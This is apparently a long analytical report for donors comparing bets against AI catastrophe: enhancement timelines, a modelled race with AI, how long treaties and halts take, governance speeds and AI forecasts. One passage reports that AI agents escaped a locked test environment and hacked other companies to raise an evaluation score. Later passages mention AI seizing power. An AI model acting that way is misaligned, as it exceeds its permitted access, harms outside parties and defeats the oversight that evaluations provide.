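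Benson-Tilsen wants to use electrodes to link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains. He estimates that a large improvement in problem-solving would need more than a million connections. In 2024 implants had fewer than 10,000, and they killed more neurons than they recorded. Each tenfold increase could take several years. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a screen already sends information into the brain well. The hard part is connecting with a person's existing thoughts and skills, whose format neuroscientists can't read. If neuroscientists began to decode that format, AI researchers might find a use for the discovery first.

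Adult enhancement also lacks data comparable to what geneticists have. A researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year has one result, which is hard to interpret because people do better on intelligence tests with practice. The volunteer might also need years to develop new ways of thinking before the benefit became clear. Animals are useful mainly for checking safety, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. The experiments would be slow and expensive, and each would depend on the one before. A programme that needed ten two-year rounds would take about as long as raising a child, with less reason to expect success.

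Some people who were more hopeful now share this view. kman, who co-wrote *How to Make Superbabies*, had earlier published a post arguing for editing the genes of adults. In 2026 kman called that post "very overly optimistic" and said that the plan would need big breakthroughs both in editing and in getting the editors into the brain, and that a small project could not make progress on them. kman still thought adult enhancement was worth pursuing and was starting an organisation to map out the possible methods, but considered it much harder than changing the genes of future children, which kman thought was quite likely to work within a couple of decades.

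For the donor, the adult route is better seen as a long shot with an unknown lead time than as a faster version of reprogenetics. It could help within fifteen years, which reprogenetics almost certainly can't.

### A model of the race

In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen models the race between human intelligence enhancement and AI. He assumes that enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment in the first 20 years after an enhancement method exists. They then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, with the total time for the stages following an Erlang distribution. Under these assumptions, the average wait from method to solution is 40 years, and the chance of a solution within 50 years is about 93%.

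The hazard rate stays constant, so dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it. The model also assumes that dangerous AI will cause disaster unless the plan has already succeeded, and that enhancement doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives. Benson-Tilsen says these are simplifications, and that giving the enhanced researchers such a high chance of success is arguably optimistic.

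At a hazard rate of 5%, starting the plan in 5 years instead of 10 reduces the risk of disaster by about 2.3 percentage points. Starting in 5 years instead of 15 reduces it by 4.2 points, and starting in 10 instead of 20 reduces it by 3.2. If the hazard rate is 3%, starting in 10 years instead of 15 reduces the risk by 3.1 points. His rule of thumb is that each year gained reduces the risk by a third to a half of a percentage point.

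These published figures are all differences between one starting date and another, so they don't show how likely the plan is to finish in time. The same model can be used to calculate that. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% a year and the method arrives in year 5. The children are ready in year 25, and the chance that dangerous AI has not arrived by then is 0.95²⁵, or 27.7%. If it hasn't, the researchers must then complete ten stages of research before it does. They have a 90.7% chance of completing each stage in time, and so a 37.7% chance of completing all ten. Multiplying 27.7% by 37.7% gives the plan a 10.4% chance of finishing in time.

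In general, if the hazard rate is h and the method arrives in s years, the chance of finishing in time is

(1 − h)^(s + 20) × [1 / (1 + 2λ)]¹⁰, where λ = −ln(1 − h).

The results in the following table are a new calculation from Benson-Tilsen's model, not figures that he published.

| Hazard rate | Method exists now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30.1% | 25.9% | 22.2% | 19.1% |
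| 5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The hazard rate matters far more than the starting date. If the method arrives in five years, a donor who puts the hazard rate at 3% would give the plan about a one-in-four chance of finishing, while one who puts it at 10% would give it about one in a hundred. Even if the method arrived tomorrow, the second donor's estimate would stay below one in fifty. A halt would improve these odds by lowering the hazard rate while the halt lasted.

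Getting the technology sooner would save time, and so would helping the enhanced researchers work faster. At a 5% hazard rate, having the method now instead of in five years raises the chance of success from 10.4% to 13.5%. If the method still took five years but the enhanced researchers completed each stage in one year instead of two, the chance would rise to 16.8%. This is a good reason to prepare the field for them by writing down what today's researchers have learned and which approaches have failed. But if society insisted on seeing one cautious generation grow up first, delaying the strong method by 20 years, the chance would fall to 3.7%.

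Speeding up the plan is worth most to someone with fairly long timelines. Bringing the method forward from year 10 to year 5 is worth 3.1 points at a hazard rate of 1%, 3.9 points at 2%, and only 0.4 points at 10%. Speed matters less when the hazard is very low, because the plan will probably finish anyway, or when it is high, because the plan will probably fail however quickly it starts.

### Is AI coming too soon?

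People often tell Benson-Tilsen that reprogenetics is pointless because artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too close. By AGI he means AI that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years.

If anything, that concession is too small. A child conceived today would be 14 by then, and the technology doesn't exist yet. If it takes another five years to develop, and the children need 20 more to grow up, they would be too late to help with almost any deadline in the first 25 years. The chance of a deadline in that period is 53% at an annual hazard rate of 3%, 72% at 5%, and 93% at 10%.

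Benson-Tilsen's first answer is that nobody should be so confident about early dates. He thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 80% on AGI within 15 years, which is roughly what a constant 10% chance each year implies. He thinks today's systems owe most of their abilities to copying what people have already worked out, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found the ideas they would need for a machine that thinks for itself. He also expects AI coding tools to do little for the research that matters most, because code isn't the bottleneck there. A reader objected that the newest models were discovering new theorems. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had never expressed much scepticism about theorem proving, but the objection still has force, because a new theorem is at least some evidence that a system can do more than copy.

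He also argues that enhancement is badly neglected, and asks whether you would "rather be the 3000th person working on AI safety" or the third trying to speed up enhancement. If the field really is that small, one more person or grant could do an unusual amount to bring the technology sooner, though the children would still take just as long to grow up. A further argument, that people in a desperate position should play for the few outcomes in which they could still win, is really about which futures to plan for. He adds that a credible plan for producing brilliant humans might weaken the case for building AGI, though he presumes the effect would not be very large.

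Suppose that enhancement would save the world in year 50, and that extra work now could bring this forward to year 40. The benefit is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the ten years between. At a constant hazard rate of 5% per year, that chance is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or 5.2%. At 10% per year, it is just under 1%. Benson-Tilsen concludes that even people who expect AGI soon should care, since reducing extinction risk by a single percentage point is worth a great deal.

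The sums are right, but they are for a very favourable case, in which the enhanced people are certain to succeed and the extra work gains ten full years. If they instead have a 50% chance of success and a donor's money brings the date forward by two years, the benefit is 0.4 points at a hazard rate of 5%, and 0.06 points at 10%. Benson-Tilsen himself acknowledged in his 2022 post that gaining five or ten years might not be plausible.

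A constant hazard rate also fixes how much probability is left for the distant future. Someone who expects AGI either within 20 years or not for centuries might give only a 1% chance to the decade between years 40 and 50, in which case the whole ten-year gain can't be worth more than one percentage point. Even 0.4 points might still be a bargain if a few million dollars could buy it, but the donor would have to compare it with what the same money could do elsewhere.

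### Enhanced people might speed up AI

Even if the children grow up in time, some of them may go to work for AI companies or invent a better way of building AI on their own. *HIA and X-risk part 2* is Benson-Tilsen's own list of reasons to fear this. He doesn't believe all of them, but he says some give him real pause.

The most worrying effect of human intelligence enhancement would be on exploratory research into new kinds of AI. This work depends more on difficult ideas than on money, so unusually clever people would speed it up more than most other activities. Governments would also find it hard to restrict, because it needs no giant data centre. Regulation would gain much less from greater intelligence, since it depends on patient explanation and negotiation. Alignment research might gain less as well. People building AI can try many things at once and see which work, but alignment researchers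 can't run the most important experiments until a dangerous system exists. They also often have to understand one problem before they can start on the next. Alignment may need a few extraordinary people, whereas AI development can use large numbers of fairly clever ones.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen had argued the opposite. Building something that kills everyone is easier than building something that helps, so safety research is shorter of ideas than AGI development and has more to gain from better thinkers. Smarter developers would also see the danger in their own work sooner. And if a large group of obviously brilliant people warned against AGI, others would find them harder to dismiss.

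People who are already highly intelligent offer some discouraging evidence. One reader observed that almost none of the millions of people with IQs above 145 are trying to reduce the risk from AI, even now that the warnings are well known. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking the question through but expected to conclude that enhancement was valuable. He may be right about people far more able than anyone working today, but nobody can check that in advance.

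The 2022 model leaves this effect out. If the hazard rate is 5% until the enhanced people start work in year 25, and then rises to 7% because some of them join the AI industry, the chance of finishing alignment in time falls from 10.4% to 7.2%. That is still better than nothing, but only because the model assumes that disaster is otherwise certain, so enhanced people can't reduce humanity's chances even if they make it come sooner. The objection is more serious for someone who expects a treaty or ordinary alignment research to have a good chance of working by the middle of the century, because the enhanced generation could then speed up AI in a world that would otherwise have survived.

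## How long do a halt and slower governance work take?

The leaders of the United States and China could announce a halt tomorrow, but persuading them, agreeing terms, and checking that both sides have really stopped takes years. Once both leaders wanted a verified halt, an emergency effort could perhaps have one working in a year or two. At the pace of past treaties, it would more likely take five years or longer. Nobody knows how long the persuading will take or whether it will succeed. Governance work varies in how long it takes, and some of it isn't slow.

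### The stages of a halt

Leaders first have to want a halt. Negotiators then have to agree on a text, and governments have to sign it and usually ratify it. Inspectors have to find the AI chips and watch how their owners use them. Finally, the signatories have to deal with anyone who cheats or refuses to join.

Scher and colleagues sketch one way through these stages. The American and Chinese leaders begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Both governments start tracking chips and funding research on verification. They then set up secure channels between senior officials, confidentially report their most consequential AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits and try out inspection methods only after these steps, and the treaty takes effect once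 those methods work. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and give no dates for it.

Writing the treaty would take less time than the other stages. Besides MIRI's full draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered the text of a moratorium, with principles borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Treaties that governments have signed are a better guide to how long the other stages take.

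### How long did similar treaties take?

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |

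The totals depend on when the count starts. The United States put a draft non-proliferation treaty before the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1965, but the UN General Assembly had called for such a treaty in December 1961, more than eight years before it came into force. Governments began negotiating about the ozone layer in January 1982 and signed a framework convention in 1985, so the Montreal Protocol's two years were the final part of a seven-year process.

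Supporters of a halt can find some encouragement in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that governments signed only two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. A few companies made most of the chemicals that damage ozone, much as a few companies make AI chips. But DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes, whereas AI companies have nothing to offer investors in place of more capable AI. Monitoring stations detected a banned gas in the air when factories in eastern China resumed producing it in the 2010s, but no such station could detect a secret training run.

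The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required countries to forgo weapons they didn't have. The five recognised nuclear powers kept theirs, and two of them, France and China, didn't join until 1992. A halt would be harder to negotiate because it would most restrict the two countries leading in AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match for inspections. Ordinary companies make many of the ingredients of chemical weapons, so governments had to let foreign inspectors into private factories. The talks moved slowly until 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues base their "challenge inspections" on those in the convention. If talks on a halt treaty began next year and followed the same timetable, the treaty would come into force in 2044.

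Governments have sometimes moved much faster. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and it was in force by October. They had spent most of the previous five years failing to agree on a complete ban, largely because they couldn't settle how many inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes. They succeeded by leaving underground tests out. An AI treaty could similarly cover only data centres too large to hide. Governments might agree on such a treaty quickly, but it would protect less each year as smaller clusters became able to train dangerous systems.

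Leaders can agree to a halt faster still if they don't insist on verifying it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later. Neither agreed to inspections, and American officials were still arguing decades later about whether Russia had done everything it promised. A halt on those terms might gain a few months, but each side would have strong reasons to suspect the other of continuing in secret.

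### What inspectors would need

No government has a full list of the clusters above 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would move into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues propose requiring owners to report these clusters, then comparing the reports with several years of sales records from chip and server makers. Intelligence agencies would look for unusual electricity use, and inspectors would visit suspicious sites. A visit would settle most cases, since a large data centre is unmistakable from inside. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are once governments had fitted seals and tightened security, but owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to move them.

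Nobody has tried to impose a halt, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. Governments already know roughly where the biggest data centres are and might secure them within six to nine months. Smaller clusters could take another year or two.

Engineers haven't finished the tamper-resistant hardware that would let a chip report what it is doing, so Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. The halt could start before the hardware is ready, but it would need many trained inspectors whom both sides trusted. Inspectors would also have to interview researchers, because the treaty restricts some research as well as computation. The interviews may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

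Most of the preparation could start before any leader wants a halt, as Barnett and Scher propose for their Off Switch. Scher and colleagues list steps to take now, such as funding trial inspections with satellite images, recruiting people who understand verification, and opening hotlines between American and Chinese officials. Doing this work early shortens the time needed after leaders are persuaded, when very little time may be left.

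Waiting also makes a halt harder to verify. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. To maintain the same level of control, the size at which clusters must be monitored would have to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s today would become about five after a year and fewer than two after two years. After four and a half years, the time it took to negotiate and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would be about a ninth of one chip. The halt treaty's limits on research could slow this decline only once that treaty was in force.

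So a halt has to come before dangerous AI does, and before training such a system becomes too easy to hide. The second deadline is approximate, because the 16-chip limit is deliberately cautious and governments could accept a looser one. But a treaty that took seventeen years would very probably miss that deadline, even if dangerous AI were thirty years away.

The United States and China could begin a halt by themselves and use the time before others catch up to bring in or restrain the rest of the world. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years.

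A halt could take eight years to start working if leaders take two years to persuade, negotiation and ratification move at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors need another eighteen months. It could take fifteen months if leaders are already persuaded, negotiators start from an existing draft and finish in six months, both governments apply the treaty as soon as they sign it, and inspectors secure the large data centres in nine months more. The faster timeline is only a guess, and it would require two governments that distrust each other to do almost everything right the first time.

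### How far did opinion move in 2026?

Support for slowing down spread through the AI industry within weeks. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He later said that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to prepare.

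A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to help countries work together on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the employees wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

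In mid-September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for that. He published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in favour of slower development, and both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI before the summit, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. On 26 September both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White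 House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so the talks are less like MIRI's proposal than their name suggests.

That announcement came 67 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two presidents had other business and would probably have met anyway, so the breach doesn't fully explain the announcement. Still, a diplomatic step that MIRI had placed in the second stage of its path happened within ten weeks of an alarming event.

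Nothing binding followed. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It was voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within about a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

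When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The United States and China had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024, so extending that principle took two years, and they still have no way to check it.

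*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The law would also create powers to pace development more generally. Amodei is the most prominent advocate of a slowdown among the heads of AI companies, but he opposes a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

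Even his milder plan met opposition. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) noted that the politics may shift in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Trump could still veto what they pass.

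The events of 2026 are good evidence that people can become willing to discuss slowing down within months, but much weaker evidence about how long a halt would take. That year, employees signed a letter, executives wrote essays, and two governments opened a line of communication, but none of them gave up anything they would badly miss. No binding halt exists, and the two governments have announced no negotiations on one.

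### Does a nearer deadline help or hurt a halt?

People may work much harder for a halt as dangerous AI gets closer, which could shorten the time it takes to achieve one. A halt could then succeed in some of the futures where the other bets fail. The simple model of a shared deadline excludes this possibility because a halt's lead time is fixed in that model.

The July breach supports this idea, since it moved even Altman, one of the best-known advocates of fast progress. Job losses might have the same effect on the wider public. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that more than 200 economists and AI experts called for action on economic disruption in July 2026, and that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream proposal among Democrats. People who worry about jobs can want AI to stop improving without believing that it threatens human extinction, and Scher and colleagues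 expect a halt to attract such allies.

Resistance to a halt also grows as companies get closer to replacing large amounts of human work, because their owners lose more by stopping. Karpf points out that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. Governments have a similar reason to resist if they expect AI to decide the next war. Each company or country might prefer that everyone stop, but each does worst if it stops alone, which is why Axios describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma is worse late in the race, because a rival that cheats for a few months might win outright.

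Even if alarm wins that contest, it has to come early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders take the danger seriously only when three-quarters of the time before the deadline has gone. With a deadline in year 20, they have five years left to act. With a deadline in year 4, they have one. In general, if a fraction f of the time has gone before leaders act and the halt then needs m years, it will be ready in time only if

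T > m / (1 − f).

The fast path takes fifteen months, so with f at 0.75 it works if the deadline is more than five years away. Negotiating, ratifying and inspecting at the slower pace takes six years, so it works only if the deadline is more than 24 years away, about as long as reprogenetics needs. Preparation matters so much because each year saved after the alarm makes it possible to meet a deadline four years earlier.

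If a frightening incident instead always came three years before the deadline, there would be enough time for a fifteen-month halt whether the deadline was in year 4 or year 40. An incident might also come very early by luck, as the July breach may have done. Nobody knows which pattern is right, and rapid progress could leave almost no time between the first serious warning and the disaster.

How far the halt shares the other bets' fate can be put in one formula. Take an ordinary slow bet, such as reprogenetics, that can't succeed in short futures and succeeds with probability p in long ones. Let the halt succeed with probability a in those short futures and b in the long ones, and let q again be the chance of a long future. The covariance between the two successes is

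q(1 − q)p(b − a).

Everything else in that expression is positive, so its sign depends on whether b is larger than a. If the halt is more likely to work in long futures, the two bets tend to succeed and fail together. If it is equally likely to work in both, they are independent. If alarm makes it more likely to work in short futures, the halt is a hedge, because it tends to succeed when the other bet fails.

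The table uses the earlier figures of q = 0.4 and p = 0.5, and the halt has a 20% chance overall in every row.

| How the halt depends on the deadline | Chance in short futures (a) | Chance in long futures (b) | At least one of the two bets succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works only in long futures | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Somewhat likelier in long futures | 15% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Deadline makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 36% |
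| Works only in short futures | 33.3% | 0% | 40% |

The second row seems closest to the truth. A deadline that is too early for reprogenetics can still leave twenty years for diplomacy, so the halt should have some chance in many of the futures where the children grow up too late. It almost certainly has no chance if the deadline is a year away, because even frightened leaders need time to check on each other. More time also allows more attempts at a halt, but it gives chips and better algorithms longer to spread. The halt therefore shares some failures with the enhancement bet, but considerably fewer than the donor would assume from its eight-year timetable.

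### Governance work that takes months

Legislatures are slow, but company boards and presidents can be much faster. People who work in AI governance often talk as if all of it were slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

A company can change its own rules within weeks. OpenAI paused training as soon as it understood the July breach. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and they had started by November. Parekh reports that a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit is already running there. But a company can drop such rules just as fast when a competitor pulls ahead.

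Emergency powers are nearly as quick. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, requiring AI companies to tell the government about their largest training runs. The order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, gave officials 90 days to set up the requirement. A government that already has the legal power and a worked-out plan could order a domestic pause in a similar time. Without a plan, officials would have to decide during a crisis which chips to switch off.

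New public bodies can be set up quickly. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. It did this by hiring experienced researchers from outside government. This would have been much harder in a country with few such researchers.

### National laws

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began to apply in February 2025. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce those duties followed a year later.

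The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, the last major part of the Act would take effect more than seven years after the Commission first proposed the law.

The parts of the EU AI Act that matter most for dangerous AI took less time than the rest. The original proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the first of these rules applied less than three years later. They could act this quickly because a bill was already going through Parliament. Preparing legislation that seems premature may therefore make it easier to add stricter rules if an alarming event later makes them popular.

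Other governments have been quicker. China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect four months later, in August. California legislators introduced a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September but signed a milder bill a year later. That law took effect in January 2026, just under two years after the first bill was introduced.

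The United States has no comparable federal law. A White House national framework that would override state AI laws was still a proposal in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress might pass a bill within months of a severe incident, but two to five years is a more sensible guess in ordinary conditions. An agency would then need time to write detailed rules, and court challenges from companies would take more time.

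### Work that takes five years or more

A new research field has to attract people, train them and earn officials' trust before it influences anything. Research on governing AI by controlling computing power had only a handful of authors in 2018. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and a year later Biden's executive order used the amount of computation in a training run to decide which companies had to report. It is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed to either decision, but the case suggests that a new field can influence policy within five years if its subject becomes urgent, and that without that luck it could easily take ten.

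Gaining influence through a government career is slower. A graduate who joins a ministry at 24 might advise a senior official within three years, but would rarely run anything important before their mid-thirties. A reasonable guess is that someone who starts now would need eight to fifteen years to gain real authority. Established experts can get there much sooner. A government in a hurry might appoint a professor or an engineer within weeks, so a donor who expects advanced AI soon could pay to brief such people instead of training graduates.

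Safety institutions in China matter especially for a halt, since Scher and colleagues expect both countries to want to verify it independently. Chinese leaders will need technical advisers they trust, and foreign donors can do little to build that trust faster. In February 2025, Chinese organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to safety institutes abroad. It could become influential very quickly if Xi wanted it to. Otherwise, five to ten years seems a fair guess for how long that would take.

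A halt itself depends on some of this slow work. Inspectors need methods from a research field and managers who know how to run an inspectorate, and Chinese negotiators need advisers who can tell them whether a proposed method would catch American cheating. If people start that work now, a halt could be quick once leaders want one, but if they wait until then, the years spent building the field will be added to the years spent persuading leaders. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same argument about the July letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, where he says that without groundwork in advance, cooperation will come too late or by much worse means.

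In the table, "measured" means that at least one real case took about that long. Most measured ranges rest on one to three cases, and applying the time an old treaty took to AI is still guesswork.

| Work | Lead time | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading leaders to want a binding halt | Months to decades, or never | Guess; a US–China incident channel took about ten weeks |
| Halt without inspections, once leaders want one | Days to months | Measured for nuclear cuts in 1991 |
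| Verified halt, emergency effort, once leaders want one | 1–2 years | Guess |
| Verified halt at the pace of past treaties, once talks begin | 3–19 years | Measured for entry into force (2–17 years); guess for inspections (1–2 more) |
| Company policy | Days to 3 months | Measured |
| Emergency government orders | 3–6 months | Measured at the lower end |
| New public body with outside experts | 6–12 months | Measured at the lower end |
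| National or state law | 4 months (China), 1–2 years (California), 3–7 years (EU) | Measured, though the latest EU dates are still ahead |
| US federal law on advanced AI | 2–5 years, or months after a severe incident | Guess |
| New research field with influence on policy | 5–10 years | Guess, with one case near the lower end |
| Junior officials reaching senior posts | 8–15 years | Guess |
| Influential safety institutions in China | 5–10 years | Guess |

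## How likely is it that there will be enough time?

A halt that takes eight years can help only if the deadline comes after 2034, and enhanced children who take 25 years to arrive and grow up can help only if it comes after 2051. The chance that the deadline comes late enough is q in the earlier formula, and it has to be estimated from forecasts of advanced AI. Recent forecasts imply that the chance of having another 25 years is between about 7% and almost 60%. Forecasters disagree about AI itself, but they also predict the dates of different events and make different assumptions about whether anyone will slow development.

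### Which event is the deadline?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates dates for several AI milestones. The first is the automated coder, which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. The third is AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, or "top-expert AI" for short. Other forecasters estimate dates for the full automation of work, which would probably take longer because employers have to adopt the technology.

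None of these is exactly the deadline a donor needs. That deadline is the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes it from the arrival of an AI with particular abilities. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, forecasts something close to the point of no return in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He estimates when there will be AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that he thinks of this as "the deadline for alignment".

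Of the common milestones, top-expert AI is the best substitute for the deadline. The automated coder comes too early, because governments can still sign a treaty after AI has replaced software engineers. Full automation probably comes too late, because an AI could seize power long before it had replaced people in every job. A company could use a superhuman AI researcher to build much stronger systems within months, though that milestone is not itself the deadline.

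People also disagree about how soon superintelligence would become dangerous. Ord thinks a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate, who would need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks people would have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). A superintelligence may need the delay Ord describes to perform well as a chief executive, but it might not need that kind of experience to take over, so a donor would be unwise to count on the extra time.

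### Coding speed, revenue and task length

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combined three methods of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. The method they favour starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated in August that programmers were working twice as fast with AI as without it, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The simple version of the method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, and he thought it was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

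The result depends only moderately on today's speed-up. Starting from 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, would take about nine doublings instead of four and move the date to the spring of 2030.

The second method uses the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project extends that trend to the revenue its forecasters would expect of a company that had just built an automated coder. The third method extends the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a year.

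Each forecaster weights the three methods and then adjusts the result by judgement. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for anything the model left out. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

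### The shorter forecasts of November 2026

Within three months the group had brought its forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration.

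Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of reaching that figure by November below 4%. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

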